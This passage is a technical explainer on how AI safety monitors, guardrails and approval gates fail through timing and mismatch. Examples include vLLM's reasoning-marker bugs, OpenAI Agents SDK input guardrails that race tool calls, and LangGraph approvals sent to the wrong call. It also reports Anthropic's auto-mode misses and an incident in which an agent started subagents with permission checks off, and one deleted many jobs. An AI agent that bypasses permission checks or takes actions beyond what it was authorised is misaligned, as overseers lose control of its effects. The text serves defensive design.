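A monitor that scores the draft's guesses must discard its score for "largest", because "capital" has replaced that word at the same position. If the gate stored scores only by token number, it could apply the old score to the new word. A monitor that reads the main model's activations can score "Paris", "is" and "the" in the pass that accepts them, but it can't score "capital", or any other newly written token, until the next pass. The gate could release the first three tokens immediately and hold only "capital".

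The draft model may also have a different tokenizer from the target model. vLLM 0.25.0 added support for speculative decoding with such draft models, so one token the draft model proposes may not correspond to one token in the target model.

### The missed end of the reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, with a special marker token between the two. If a client requests JSON, vLLM normally uses a grammar mask to restrict the answer but not the reasoning, so it has to detect when the model writes the marker.

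vLLM does this by searching the tokens from the latest step. It works out where they begin from two counters:

start of search = tokens counted as processed − placeholders for tokens not yet received

With asynchronous scheduling, vLLM increases the first counter before the GPU does the work, then reduces it if the main model rejects some guesses. The second counter changes separately. oneraghavan (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix reasoning end token missed by should_advance under async scheduling*, explained that the result could be too high when speculative decoding was also on.

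In one production case, vLLM had just added the tokens 9, 198, 248069 and 271. The marker, 248069, was the third of these, at index 5974, so the search should have started at 5972, but it started at 5975. oneraghavan reports that nothing was left to search, although by these numbers token 271 should have been at 5975. Either way, the search started after the marker. Later searches started even further along, so vLLM never found the marker and never switched on the grammar.

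This bug affected the format of answers, not a safety verdict. But a monitor that ignores the reasoning and waits for the same marker could miss the marker in the same way and leave the entire answer unchecked.

### Checking tokens before adding them to the answer

oneraghavan's proposed repair, pull request 43526, gave the search function the new tokens directly, so it no longer had to calculate where they began. Four new tests and 13 existing ones passed. Then another developer, huanghuan3, pointed out that finding the marker did not solve the whole problem.

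Speculative decoding could add the tokens 248069, 271 and 71093 in one step. The first is the marker, and huanghuan3 suggested that the last might open a Markdown code block. By the time vLLM found the marker, the model had already chosen the other two tokens without the grammar, and turning the grammar on for the next step could not remove them.

The grammar could also track the wrong position in the output. If the model had already written the opening brace of a JSON object but the grammar had not processed it, the grammar would still require an opening brace, so the answer would begin with two.

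sfbemerk (2026), in *[Bugfix] Grammar ignored when reasoning ends within speculated tokens*, reproduced the formatting error with Qwen3-8B. sfbemerk used the same model for the draft and the final answer so that the model would accept most of the guesses, making the bug more likely to appear. The prompt asked for a fantasy hero as JSON inside a Markdown code block, but the request's settings required JSON alone. The answer included the Markdown before the repair and contained only valid JSON afterward.

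oneraghavan closed pull request 43526 in favor of number 43424, which adds a pre-commit filter. The filter examines each group of new tokens before vLLM adds them to the answer. It finds the marker, leaves the reasoning before it alone, and checks the tokens after it against the grammar. If one of those tokens is invalid, the filter cuts the group short. In huanghuan3's example, it could keep the marker and remove the start of the Markdown block before any of it became part of the answer.

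liuyanyi, in *[Bugfix] Validate post-reasoning structured output tokens in spec decode*, separately proposed much the same method and compared it with a broader repair, pull request 36138, which applies the right mask at each position while the main model checks the guesses. The broader repair prevents invalid tokens earlier, but vLLM may have to move the grammar forward through the guesses and then back. Checking just before the tokens join the answer changes less of the system, but it can waste tokens the model has already computed.

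liuyanyi left the check off by default. Some models mark the end of their reasoning with several tokens, and searching for such a marker caused a significant drop in speed. The pull request was still open in May 2026 and conflicted with newer changes to vLLM.

vLLM's grammar module from June 2026 still calculated the start of the search from the two counters and did not contain the pre-commit filter. The notes for version 0.29.0 list two later corrections near the same boundary. One removes false grammar errors after reasoning ends during speculative decoding. The other limits the search for the marker to the current turn of the conversation, which suggests that vLLM could previously mistake a marker in an earlier turn for a new one.

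The boundary can also be wrong in the other direction, so that rules meant for the answer are applied to the reasoning. In *The latest community version appears to be buggy*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user posted an error from a June 2026 development version of vLLM. The grammar had rejected four tokens ending in token 248069, and vLLM had terminated the request. If 248069 was again the end-of-reasoning marker, vLLM had made this mistake. The cause can't be established from the log alone, but another user in the thread reported that Qwen3.6 often stopped after its reasoning.

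One step can contain both reasoning and answer text. If a safety gate has different rules for the two, it should locate the boundary and check the tokens on each side under the rules that apply to them before it releases any.

### Transcripts and audio

Voice systems add another difference in units. A monitor often reads a transcript and counts characters, while the user hears audio, which the application measures in milliseconds. The model can also produce speech faster than it plays, so the application buffers the extra audio.

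Suppose a model generates speech and its transcript at 75 characters per second, and the speech plays at 15 characters per second. The monitor checks the transcript every 100 characters, which was the default interval for voice agents in OpenAI's agent toolkit in 2025. Each check takes half a second. A harmful sentence runs from character 310 to 350, so the check at character 400 catches it.

That verdict arrives after 5.8 seconds. By then, the model has produced about 437 characters, but the user has heard only about 87. The harmful sentence would not begin to play until 20.7 seconds, so the gate has almost 15 seconds to stop it. But if the application also shows the transcript as it arrives, the user may already have read the sentence.

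The application must clear the buffer as well as stop the model, because the buffer still holds about 350 characters of speech, including the harmful sentence. It should also record how much audio it has played, since neither the length of the transcript nor the position of the last check shows what the user heard. OpenAI's Realtime API, its interface for live voice conversations, handles interruptions with a `conversation.item.truncate` event. The application uses this event to report the playback position in milliseconds, and the server removes the audio the user did not hear.

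Masking only the harmful sentence is harder, because the gate has to convert character positions to playback times. At an average of 15 characters per second, it would calculate that the sentence plays from 20.7 to 23.3 seconds. But that estimate would be wrong if the reply mentioned "$1,250,000" earlier. The amount has ten characters in the transcript, which would take 0.7 seconds at the average speed, but saying "one million two hundred fifty thousand dollars" takes about 3.1 seconds. Everything after it would play 2.4 seconds later than calculated, so the mask would silence mostly harmless speech and let the user hear nearly all of the harmful sentence. The gate needs a timestamp for each word to mask the right part of the audio.

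## Guardrails that run while the agent is already acting

An application can remove flagged text from the screen. An agent's actions are often harder to reverse, because its tools can send emails, move money or delete files. Each of these is an effect, meaning a change visible outside the system. If the monitor runs while the agent is acting, a correct "block" verdict can arrive after the effect has occurred.

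### The race in OpenAI's Agents SDK

An agent is a language model running in a loop. A program sends the model a conversation and a list of tools, and the model replies with text, tool calls or both. The program runs the requested tools, adds their results to the conversation and calls the model again. Each pass is a turn, and the loop usually ends when the model answers without calling a tool.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has separate guardrails for the user's input, the agent's final output and individual tool calls. A guardrail that finds a violation can trigger a tripwire, which is meant to halt the run. By default, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the model's first turn.

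Suppose a company forbids its agent to delete files, and a user asks it to delete one. The guardrail takes 2 seconds to judge the request, while the model takes 1.2 seconds to choose a tool:

| Time | Input guardrail | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | starts checking the request | starts its first turn |
| 1.2 s | still checking | calls the deletion tool |
| 1.3 s | still checking | the file is gone |
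| 2.0 s | triggers the tripwire | the run stops |

This is a late verdict, not a misattributed one. If the model had taken 3 seconds to choose a tool, the tripwire would have stopped the run in time. A developer who tests with a fast guardrail and a slow model may never see the problem.

An output guardrail would not help here. According to OpenAI's documentation, output guardrails always run after the agent has finished, by which time its tools have run too. If the agent deleted the file and replied "Done", the guardrail would check only that reply.

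### From a rejected change to a blocking option

In March 2025, *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025), pull request 394, proposed making the agent wait for input guardrails to finish before its first step, using the example of a rule against deleting files. A maintainer, rm-openai, closed it three days later because the SDK was behaving as intended and documented. Developers who wanted to wait could run their own check before starting the agent.

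When rach asked why, rm-openai said the reason was latency. Most requests pass the guardrail, and by then the agent has already made progress. Running the guardrail while the agent acts makes sense if the agent only writes text or looks things up, because the program can discard its work, but it is a poor default for an agent that can delete files.

Users kept reporting the problem, including in issue 889. adeelmc reported a worse problem in issue 991, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*. With version 0.1.0 of the SDK, the program received the tripwire error, but OpenAI's trace (its record of the run) showed tools running afterward. The report has a screenshot of the trace but no complete program, so it is hard to tell whether those tools had started before the error.

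Pull request 1914 proposed making every input guardrail blocking, so that no agent could start before its checks had passed. Pull request 1986 instead added an optional blocking mode to the SDK. Review of a draft showed that the turn could still run after a blocking guardrail triggered its tripwire. Waiting for a verdict only helps if the program reads it before continuing. A test should therefore check both that the guardrail finished first and that no tool ran.

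NewReleases, a site that copies software release notes, lists pull request 1986 among the changes in version 0.6.0. Developers can now set `run_in_parallel=False` in Python, or `runInParallel: false` in JavaScript, to make the check finish before the agent starts. Arcjet, which compares its own security product with the SDK, checked OpenAI's documentation on September 25, 2026, and found that parallel execution was still the default.

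A later change dealt with agents that stream their output. According to NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*, pull request 2688 stops streamed tool execution "after known input guardrail tripwire". Because the tripwire must already be known, the change can stop a tool that has not started when the tripwire triggers, but it would not prevent the deletion at 1.3 seconds.

OpenAI recommends running guardrails before the agent starts (blocking) when starting it is too costly or risky, and alongside the agent (parallel) when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. For workflows with several agents, it advises developers to put checks next to the tools that have side effects, since input guardrails run only for the first agent.

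Tool guardrails check each call before it runs, but only for functions that the developer has defined. In the Python SDK, they do not cover the built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a computer, or tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search and the code interpreter. A developer could add a guardrail to a custom `delete_file` function and still leave the agent able to delete the same file with a shell command.

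### Why cancellation does not undo an effect

When a tripwire triggers, the program can cancel the agent's task. The following program does this with the times from the table, divided by ten:

```python
import asyncio

files = {"report.txt"}

async def agent():
    await asyncio.sleep(0.12)       # the model chooses a tool
    files.remove("report.txt")      # the tool deletes the file
    await asyncio.sleep(0.30)       # the model starts another turn

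async def main():
    run = asyncio.create_task(agent())
    await asyncio.sleep(0.20)       # the guardrail finishes: "block"
    run.cancel()
    print(files)                    # set()

asyncio.run(main())
```

The cancellation works as designed and interrupts the agent during its second turn, but it does not restore the file. Python delivers a cancellation only when the task is waiting for something, so a function that never pauses runs to completion. If the function runs in a separate thread, cancelling the task that waits for it does not stop the thread.

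Cancelling a task also leaves doubt about whether its actions on other computers were completed. Suppose the agent has sent a transfer request to a payment service and is waiting for confirmation. Cancelling closes the agent's side of the exchange, but the service may already have transferred the money. The log should record the result as unknown until the program has checked with the service. If the log records "cancelled", the company may send the payment again.

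#### Guardrails left running after an error

The guardrails are tasks too, and the SDK did not always stop them. *fix(run): cancel sibling guardrail tasks when one raises* (adityasingh2400, May 2026) reports that the SDK cancelled the remaining guardrails when one triggered a tripwire, but not when one failed with an ordinary error. In its example, one guardrail fails at once and another takes half a second. The program receives the error, but the slower guardrail keeps running and prints a message afterward.

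This wastes work, and a leftover guardrail that calls a language model may complete a network request that nobody is waiting for. The SDK does not apply the leftover verdict to anything. But if the guardrail function itself writes `session.blocked = True`, and the application responds to the error by retrying with a corrected request, the old guardrail could block the new attempt. Its verdict on the first request would then be misattributed to the second. A leftover "allow" could do more harm by releasing an attempt that no guardrail had checked.

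The proposed fix, pull request 3239, cancels the unfinished guardrails and then waits for them to stop before it passes on the error. It has to wait because `cancel()` only requests cancellation and returns immediately. Two new tests and the 37 existing guardrail tests passed, but a maintainer turned the pull request back into a draft on May 9.

### When a late verdict reaches the wrong step

An agent rarely stops after one action. Suppose it acts every 4 seconds, and a monitor takes 10 seconds to judge each action. These times are close to the 3.75 seconds per step and the 10-second reasoning monitor described earlier. The agent's first three actions are:

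| Step | Time | Action | Uses the result of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | copies a customer list to a public folder | nothing earlier |
| 2 | 4 s | emails the folder's link to a partner | step 1 |
| 3 | 8 s | starts booking a meeting room | nothing earlier |

The verdict blocking step 1 arrives at 10 seconds, during step 3. If it contains only the word "stop", the gate will probably misattribute it to step 3. It would then cancel the room booking and leave the customer list public.

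The agent may also draw the wrong conclusion. If the program reports that the last action broke the rules, the agent may try to book a room some other way and keep using the public folder. Likewise, if step 3 were a bank transfer waiting for approval, a late "allow" for a harmless step 1 could release the transfer.

In general, if the agent acts every *T* seconds and the monitor takes *M* seconds, the verdict on step *n* arrives during step *n* + ⌊*M*/*T*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Here *M*/*T* is 10/4, so the verdict arrives two steps later. This assumes that the monitor can judge several steps at once. If it judges one at a time, the delay grows with each step. Step 10 happens at 36 seconds, but the monitor doesn't finish judging it until 100 seconds, when the agent is 16 steps ahead. To keep up, the monitor must run at least three checks in parallel.

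A "stop" verdict should therefore name step 1, and the program needs a record of which later steps used its result:

```python
uses = {1: [], 2: [1], 3: []}

def affected(step):
    found = {step}
    for later in sorted(uses):
        if any(earlier in found for earlier in uses[later]):
            found.add(later)
    return found

print(affected(1))    # {1, 2}
```

The program can now close the public folder and warn the partner about the link. The room booking needs no repair.

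Such a record is hard to keep complete with language models, because the result of step 1 stays in the conversation and can influence every later action, even if no argument refers to it. If a web page in step 1 contained hidden instructions, the agent might follow them in step 3. A cautious program would pause the whole run, repair steps 1 and 2, and review step 3 before continuing. The verdict must still be linked to step 1, or the program would start the repair in the wrong place.

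### Whether laboratories check before or after the action

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described monitors that judge some, but not all, of their coding agents' actions before execution.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces many of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users had accepted 93% of those prompts, and Anthropic worried that they were no longer reading them carefully. The program divides actions into three groups:

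- Reading files, searching and other actions that cannot change anything run without a classifier check.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without one, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
- Shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project wait for the classifier.

The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision. If the decision is to block, a second stage re-evaluates the action with written reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. Together, the two stages missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different.

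Those nine were classifier errors, but many had a cause that resembles misattribution. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but treated an earlier statement as permission for it. For instance, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the request did not mention. The gate applied the resulting verdict to the right action, but the verdict relied on consent the user had given for a different action.

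In auto mode, when a subagent (an agent that the main agent starts) finishes, the classifier also reviews everything the subagent did. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent receives a warning along with the results. By then the subagent's actions have happened, although the classifier checked each action in the third group separately.

OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions in place of the user. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can use. When it needs to go outside, it sends a request to the reviewer and, according to OpenAI's documentation, continues only after the reviewer approves. The paper acknowledges that the reviewer sees only actions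 for which Codex requests permission to leave the sandbox. If an operator makes the sandbox too permissive, a harmful action may never reach the reviewer.

Programs built with the Agents SDK do not get Auto-review automatically. A company could therefore use Codex, where risky actions wait for a reviewer, and also build its own agent with the SDK, where the input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent by default.

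#### Monitoring after the fact

Laboratories also monitor agents offline, by examining records of their work after they have acted. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists automatic offline monitoring of the company's internal use of Claude Code. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organization GovAI, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published information about such monitoring. GovAI recommends that companies report what share of outputs they monitor and how long detection takes. Without the detection time, outsiders cannot tell how many more steps an agent takes before the verdict on an action arrives.

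In one incident at Anthropic, an agent's subagents took actions that got no verdict. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, recounts how outdated instructions led the agent to start subagents with permission checks turned off. The monitoring system didn't cover the subagents either. Anthropic learned about them because one deleted a large number of computing jobs.

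Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agent from bypassing the permission checks. Its offline monitoring still does not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computing clusters. Faster monitoring would not have helped, because the monitor never received the actions.

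### Letting the agent work while its effects wait

A program does not have to choose between a slow agent and a late verdict. It can start the agent and the guardrail together, let the agent plan and read, and make it wait only when it reaches an effect:

```python
verdict = asyncio.create_task(check(request))     # starts at once

async def delete_file(path):
    if await asyncio.shield(verdict) != "allow":  # waits only here
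        raise PermissionError("request blocked")
    os.remove(path)
```

If the check raises an error, `await` re-raises it and the file stays where it is, so the function fails closed. Several tools may be waiting for the same verdict, and `asyncio.shield` prevents cancelling one of them from cancelling the check for all of them. Each request needs its own `verdict` variable, for the reasons given earlier about shared storage.

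Let *M* be the time the guardrail needs and *A* the time the agent needs to reach its first effect. In the file example, *M* is 2 seconds and *A* is 1.2:

| Method | Start of the first effect | Time in the example | If the request is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking guardrail | *M* + *A* | 3.2 s | the file is safe |
| Parallel guardrail, effects not held | *A* | 1.2 s | the file is gone |
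| Parallel guardrail, effects held | max(*M*, *A*) | 2.0 s | the file is safe |

Holding effects saves *M* + *A* − max(*M*, *A*), which equals the smaller of the two times. The most it can save is half of the blocking delay, which happens when *M* and *A* are equal. If an agent takes 3.75 seconds to reach its first effect, holding effects saves only 68 ms with a 68 ms classifier, and a blocking guardrail would be simpler. With a 10-second reasoning monitor, the first effect comes after 10 seconds instead of 13.75.

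This keeps most of the advantage rm-openai wanted from parallel execution, since the agent still makes progress during the check. The company pays for discarded work only when the guardrail blocks a request.

These formulas apply to a check on the user's request, which is available from the start. A check on the tool call cannot begin until the agent has written the call. If that check takes *C* seconds, the first effect can start after max(*M*, *A* + *C*) seconds. In the example, a half-second tool check would finish at 1.7 seconds, before the input guardrail, and add no delay.

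#### Actions whose results the agent needs

In a longer run, the delay depends on whether the agent needs the result of each held action. Suppose the agent takes 4 seconds to propose an action and the monitor takes 10 seconds to check it. If the agent only needs confirmation that its email is in the queue, it can continue during the check. It proposes its 20th action after 80 seconds, and that action takes effect after 90. If each action depends on the previous result, such as a booking number, every step takes 14 seconds and the 20 actions take 280. Inventing a booking number to let the agent continue would only move the error into later steps.

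The program also has to recognize which actions have effects. Reading a local file usually changes nothing, but fetching a web page can leak data, because an agent can put a password in the web address and send it to whoever runs the site. Anthropic's auto mode lets file reads through and sends web requests to the classifier.

OpenAI's hosted tools run on its own servers, so the developer's program cannot pause them until a guardrail finishes, as it can with a function like `delete_file`. A blocking input guardrail is safer for an agent with such tools.

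### Output commit and external synchrony

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. Some distributed systems recover from a crash by returning to an earlier saved state, but this cannot undo output that has already left the system. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover money it has paid out.

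The output-commit problem is that before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover the state it was in when it sent it. Messages between the system's own parts can go out earlier, because the system can roll those parts back together. An agent with held effects follows the same rule, except that it needs a safety verdict instead of a recoverable state.

Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2006) applied a related idea to files in *Rethink the Sync*. Waiting for each disk write to finish is safe but slow. Their file system let the program continue immediately, but held back anything a user could observe, such as text on the screen or a network message, until the data it depended on was safely on the disk. To someone outside the computer, the result looked the same as if the program had waited, a property they called external synchrony.

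Even in tests with heavy disk use, their system came within 7% of the speed of an ordinary file system that did not wait for writes to finish. It was up to about a hundred times faster than one that waited for every write. The gain for an agent would be much smaller, because holding effects at most halves the delay to its first effect. The file system could also combine many small writes into one, whereas a monitor usually has to judge each action.

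The operating system tracked which outputs depended on which writes, so programs did not need changes. This is harder for an agent that uses outside services. The program can hold an email it sends directly, but once a request reaches another company's server, that server controls when the request takes effect.

### Undoing effects after a late verdict

If a system cannot delay an action's effects, it can try to reverse them. It can use rollback to restore an earlier state, such as a saved copy of the files, or compensation, which is a new action that offsets the old one, such as refunding a payment.

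Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed *GoEX*, a design for running actions that language models generate. It combines undoing actions with limiting the possible damage. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to judge the code beforehand. For actions that it can't reverse, the system should restrict what the agent can access so that the worst outcome is tolerable.

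Two later systems use rollback. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) saved a copy of the file system before risky commands and restored it after failures. Every rollback in the tests succeeded, and the protection added about 1.8 seconds, or 14.5%, to each transaction. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services and undoes any repair that makes the service worse. It solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks, but that figure does not show how often rollback would contain a harmful action.

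Rollback has to start from the right step. In the earlier example, a command to undo the latest action would cancel the room booking and leave the customer list public. Restoring a copy from before step 1 would remove the public folder but could also erase changes other people made in the ten seconds since. Undoing step 1 alone avoids this, provided the system kept a separate record of what that step changed.

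Neither method can make someone forget what they have read. If the partner downloaded the customer list at 6 seconds, closing the folder at 10 seconds would not delete the partner's copy. A second email can ask the partner to delete it, but the company has to trust the answer. A refund returns the money but may not cover a fee or a missed deadline. An agent should therefore hold emails, payments and anything that publishes data until the verdict arrives, but it can edit files under version control before then, as Claude Code does.

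## Approvals that reach the wrong tool call or a changed one

Some tool calls have to wait for approval. The agent proposes an action, the program saves its state and stops, and a person or another model decides whether the action can go ahead. If a person decides, this verdict may arrive days later. If several calls are waiting, the approval gate has to match each verdict to its call. Even when it finds the right call, the call's arguments, the tool or the facts behind the verdict may have changed.

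### Decisions matched by position

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes two ways to request approval in LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building agents. In batched mode, the default, the program pauses once per turn and lists every tool call that needs a decision. The reply lists the decisions in the same order.

Suppose an agent proposes to read a contract and delete a file, and the company requires approval for both. The reviewer approves the first call and rejects the second. But the approval page sorts the calls alphabetically and returns the decisions in that order:

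```python
pending = ["read_file", "delete_file"]      # order in the request
shown = sorted(pending)                     # order on the page
choice = {"read_file": "approve", "delete_file": "reject"}

decisions = [choice[name] for name in shown]
print(dict(zip(pending, decisions)))
# {'read_file': 'reject', 'delete_file': 'approve'}
```

The gate blocks the call that reads the contract and allows the one that deletes the file. Both lists have two entries, so a length check would pass. The order makes no difference when a reviewer approves or rejects everything, so the page could seem to work for months.

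The page could put the decisions back in order by tool name, but this fails if the agent calls the same tool twice with different arguments. In LangChain's sample of a batched request, each entry has a name, arguments and a description, but no identifier. An approval in the reply is only `{"type": "approve"}`, so only its position in the list connects it to a call.

In the newer per-call mode, each tool call has its own pause, which LangChain calls an interrupt. The interrupt has an identifier and shows the reviewer's page which tool call it concerns. The reply then pairs each identifier with a decision:

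```python
{
    "interrupt-2": {"type": "reject"},       # delete_file
    "interrupt-1": {"type": "approve"},      # read_file
}
```

In per-call mode, the order no longer matters. LangChain introduced this mode in version 1.4.6 and recommends it for new agents. Developers currently have to select it, but LangChain plans to make it the default in the next major release.

### Three approvals with one identifier

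LangChain's agents run on LangGraph, a library that carries out an agent's steps and saves its state. LangChain's *LangGraph v0.4* announced that programs could answer several interrupts at once by pairing each interrupt's identifier with a reply. This works only if each interrupt has a different identifier. In LangGraph issue 6626, *interrupt() calls in parallel tools generate identical IDs, making multi-interrupt resume impossible*, AbhinaavRamesh described a case where the identifiers were all the same.

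The test program had three tools, which pretended to draw a circle, a square and a triangle. They ran in parallel, and each asked for approval. LangGraph produced three interrupts with one identifier. When the program built its reply, the three approvals became one, because a Python dictionary keeps only the last value for each key:

```python
interrupts = [("1b09", "circle"), ("1b09", "square"), ("1b09", "triangle")]
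reply = {key: f"approve {tool}" for key, tool in interrupts}
print(reply)                # {'1b09': 'approve triangle'}
```

AbhinaavRamesh reported that only one tool could continue and the other two stayed stuck. Losing replies could also do harm. If the reviewer had rejected the circle and square but approved the triangle, only the approval would remain, under an identifier that matches all three tools.

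LangGraph calculated the identifier by hashing a label for the step in which the interrupt occurred. All three tools ran in the same step, so they had the same label. LangGraph also counted the interrupts within a step but left the count out of the hash. AbhinaavRamesh suggested including it.

In a related report, *ToolNode doesn't collect all interrupts from parallel tool execution* (LangGraph issue 6624), a reply reached the wrong tool. jamesheavey ran three similar tools that only returned text about shapes, and LangGraph recorded only the square tool's interrupt. When the program answered it, LangGraph restarted all three tools and gave the square tool's answer to the circle tool.

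LangGraph probably matched the reply by position. According to LangChain, LangGraph restarts a step from the beginning after an interrupt and gives the first stored reply to the first interrupt it reaches. The square's approval request came first in jamesheavey's first run, but the circle's came first in the second.

The suggested repair of adding the count would make the identifiers different, but if the circle and square changed places in the second run, they would swap identifiers too. An identifier based on the tool call would be safer. The calls in both test programs already had names, such as "call_1", that stay the same however the tools run.

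No maintainer had yet confirmed issue 6626 in January 2026. LangGraph 1.2.20, released on November 5, includes pull request 9589, which gives each interrupt in a task its own identifier (Releasebot, *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Issue 6626 does not appear in the release notes, but the change addresses the cause that AbhinaavRamesh found. Teams with older versions can avoid the collision by running tools one at a time when they need approval.

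### Orphaned approval cards and outdated replies

An approval can also lose its connection to a tool call on the way to the user's screen. Kim (2026), in *@ai-sdk/langchain HITL interrupt fails to match tool calls in dual streamMode*, found this fault in the part of AI SDK that connects to LangChain. An application can receive an agent's work in two streams, one with messages and one with snapshots of the agent's state. AI SDK recorded tool calls from the message stream as already shown but did not add them to the table it used to match approvals.

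When an interrupt arrived, AI SDK looked for the call in that table, found nothing and generated a new identifier. The user then saw an approval card that belonged to no known tool call. Kim reported this as issue 12797 and proposed a five-line fix in pull request 12798. A member of the Vercel community team replied that the team would review it.

An orphaned card is easier to notice than two swapped approvals. If someone clicks "approve" on it and the application includes the invented identifier in the reply, the gate can detect that the identifier matches nothing and keep the call waiting. If the application sends only "approve", the gate may apply it to whatever call is waiting in that conversation.

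The same thing can happen when a page is out of date. Suppose Ana and Ben both have an approval page open for a call that deletes a draft. Ben rejects it, and the agent proposes deleting the whole folder instead. Ana's page still shows the draft, and she clicks "approve". In batched mode, her reply identifies the conversation and contains a list with one approval. The new request also has one call, so her one approval matches it, and the agent deletes the folder.

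If Ana's reply named the interrupt she had seen, the gate could detect that the reply was too old. LangGraph 1.2.20 added a strict mode that rejects outdated answers (pull request 9574). TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)* describes a similar approach for TanStack's web application libraries, where a user can resend approvals after a network failure, but not after the batch has expired or become outdated.

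LangGraph lets developers return to a saved state and run an agent again from there, which is useful for finding bugs. According to LangChain, replays before version 1.1.0 could reuse old replies, so an approval from the first run might release an action in the second run that no one had reviewed.

### One approval that runs a tool twice

Even a correctly matched approval can cause trouble if the program uses it more than once. LangChain warns that this can happen in per-call mode when a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid. The tools for the valid answers can run while their interrupts still appear to be waiting, and answering those interrupts again runs the tools a second time.

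Suppose a reviewer approves two payments and corrects the amount of a third, but leaves out a required field. The first two payments go through, but the program reports an error and the page still shows all three as waiting. The reviewer fixes the third answer and sends everything again, so the first two recipients are paid twice. LangChain advises developers to check all the answers before sending them, or to send them one at a time. Each interrupt describes the answers it accepts, so the page can check them itself.

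Automatic retries raise a similar problem. LangChain recommends setting up the review so that one approval covers a call and all its retries. This is convenient for reading a file, but a payment that seems to have failed may have gone through, and a retry would then pay twice.

The program can prevent this by sending an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt. If the payment service supports such keys, it recognizes the second request as a repeat and returns the first result.

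### Running the call that the reviewer saw

An identifier shows which call a reviewer approved, but it does not prove that the call's arguments are unchanged. In June 2026, Vercel fixed a security fault of this kind in its AI SDK. According to the release notes *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*, the server reconstructed approved calls from a conversation history supplied by the client, such as a user's browser. A malicious client could forge an approval in that history, and the server would run the call with the client's arguments.

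The repaired version checks that the arguments have the right format and that the tool requires approval. If the developer has set up a secret key, it also checks a signature, a code that a client cannot calculate without the key.

The format check alone would not protect a reviewer's decision. If a payment were changed from $40 to $4,000 after approval, it would still pass, because both amounts are valid numbers. A signature over the arguments would reveal the change, but the same signed approval could still arrive twice, so the server also has to record which approvals it has used.

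It is simpler to keep the proposed call on the server. The client then returns only an identifier and a decision:

```python
import copy, secrets

pending = {}

def propose(call):
    approval_id = secrets.token_hex(16)
    pending[approval_id] = copy.deepcopy(call)
    return approval_id

def decide(approval_id, decision):
    call = pending.pop(approval_id)       # works only once
    if decision == "approve":
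        run(call)
```

The client cannot change the arguments because the server never reads them from the reply. An unknown or already used identifier causes an error before anything runs. The server still has to check that the person answering is allowed to approve the call. It also needs to store `pending` in a database if approvals must survive a restart.

Storing the call does not fully prevent repeated actions. If the server crashes after it removes the approval but before it runs the call, the approval is lost. If it runs the call first and crashes before removing the approval, it may run the call again after restarting. An idempotency key helps here too.

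TanStack's older documentation describes a mode that rebuilds waiting tool calls from the history the client submits, so the server does not need a database. TanStack notes that this mode cannot stop someone from reusing an old reply or guarantee that an action runs exactly once.

Companies sometimes keep approvals in a separate system, such as one for managing payments. In that case, LangChain recommends that the agent submit the action as a job and save the job's identifier. When someone resumes the agent, it looks up the job's status. The message that resumes the agent shows only that the person has returned, so it does not count as approval. If the request changes, the agent must submit a new job.

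#### Changes by the reviewer

A reviewer may want to correct a call instead of rejecting it. In LangChain's batched mode, the edited call can name a different tool. Per-call mode does not allow this, and for many tools it also checks that the new arguments have the right format.

A reviewer's edit replaces the call that earlier monitors judged. If a classifier approved an email to a colleague and the reviewer then changed the recipient to a customer, the classifier's verdict would no longer apply. The gate should run the automatic checks again on the edited call, since reviewers can also make mistakes and may not know every rule.

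The system also needs to report the change to the agent. LangChain adds a note to the tool's result with a description of the call that ran and an instruction not to repeat the original. Developers can turn this note off, but the model might then treat its original request as failed and try it again.

#### Arguments that refer to something else

Comparing the exact arguments works well for a payment of $40 to a fixed account, but less well when an argument refers to something that can change. Suppose a reviewer approves `send_email(draft=7)` after reading draft 7, and a colleague then adds a paragraph. The arguments are still identical, but the agent will send text the reviewer never saw. The approval should cover the draft's content, for example by including a copy or a hash of it.

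The tool can also change after a call is approved. A reviewer may approve `delete_file("old.txt")` on Monday, when the tool moves files to the trash. If a developer changes the tool on Tuesday to delete files permanently, and the call runs on Wednesday, the file will be permanently deleted even though the reviewer only expected it to go to the trash. Storing the tool's version with the approval and comparing it with the current version before the call runs would reveal the change. However, if another company runs the tool, that company may change it without changing the version number.

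### Facts and rules that change during the wait

LangGraph restarts a step from the beginning after each interrupt, so any code before the interrupt runs again. This can change the action that a person has just approved:

```python
def refund(state):
    amount = look_up_refund(state["order"])
    answer = interrupt(f"Refund ${amount}?")
    if answer == "approve":
        pay(amount)
```

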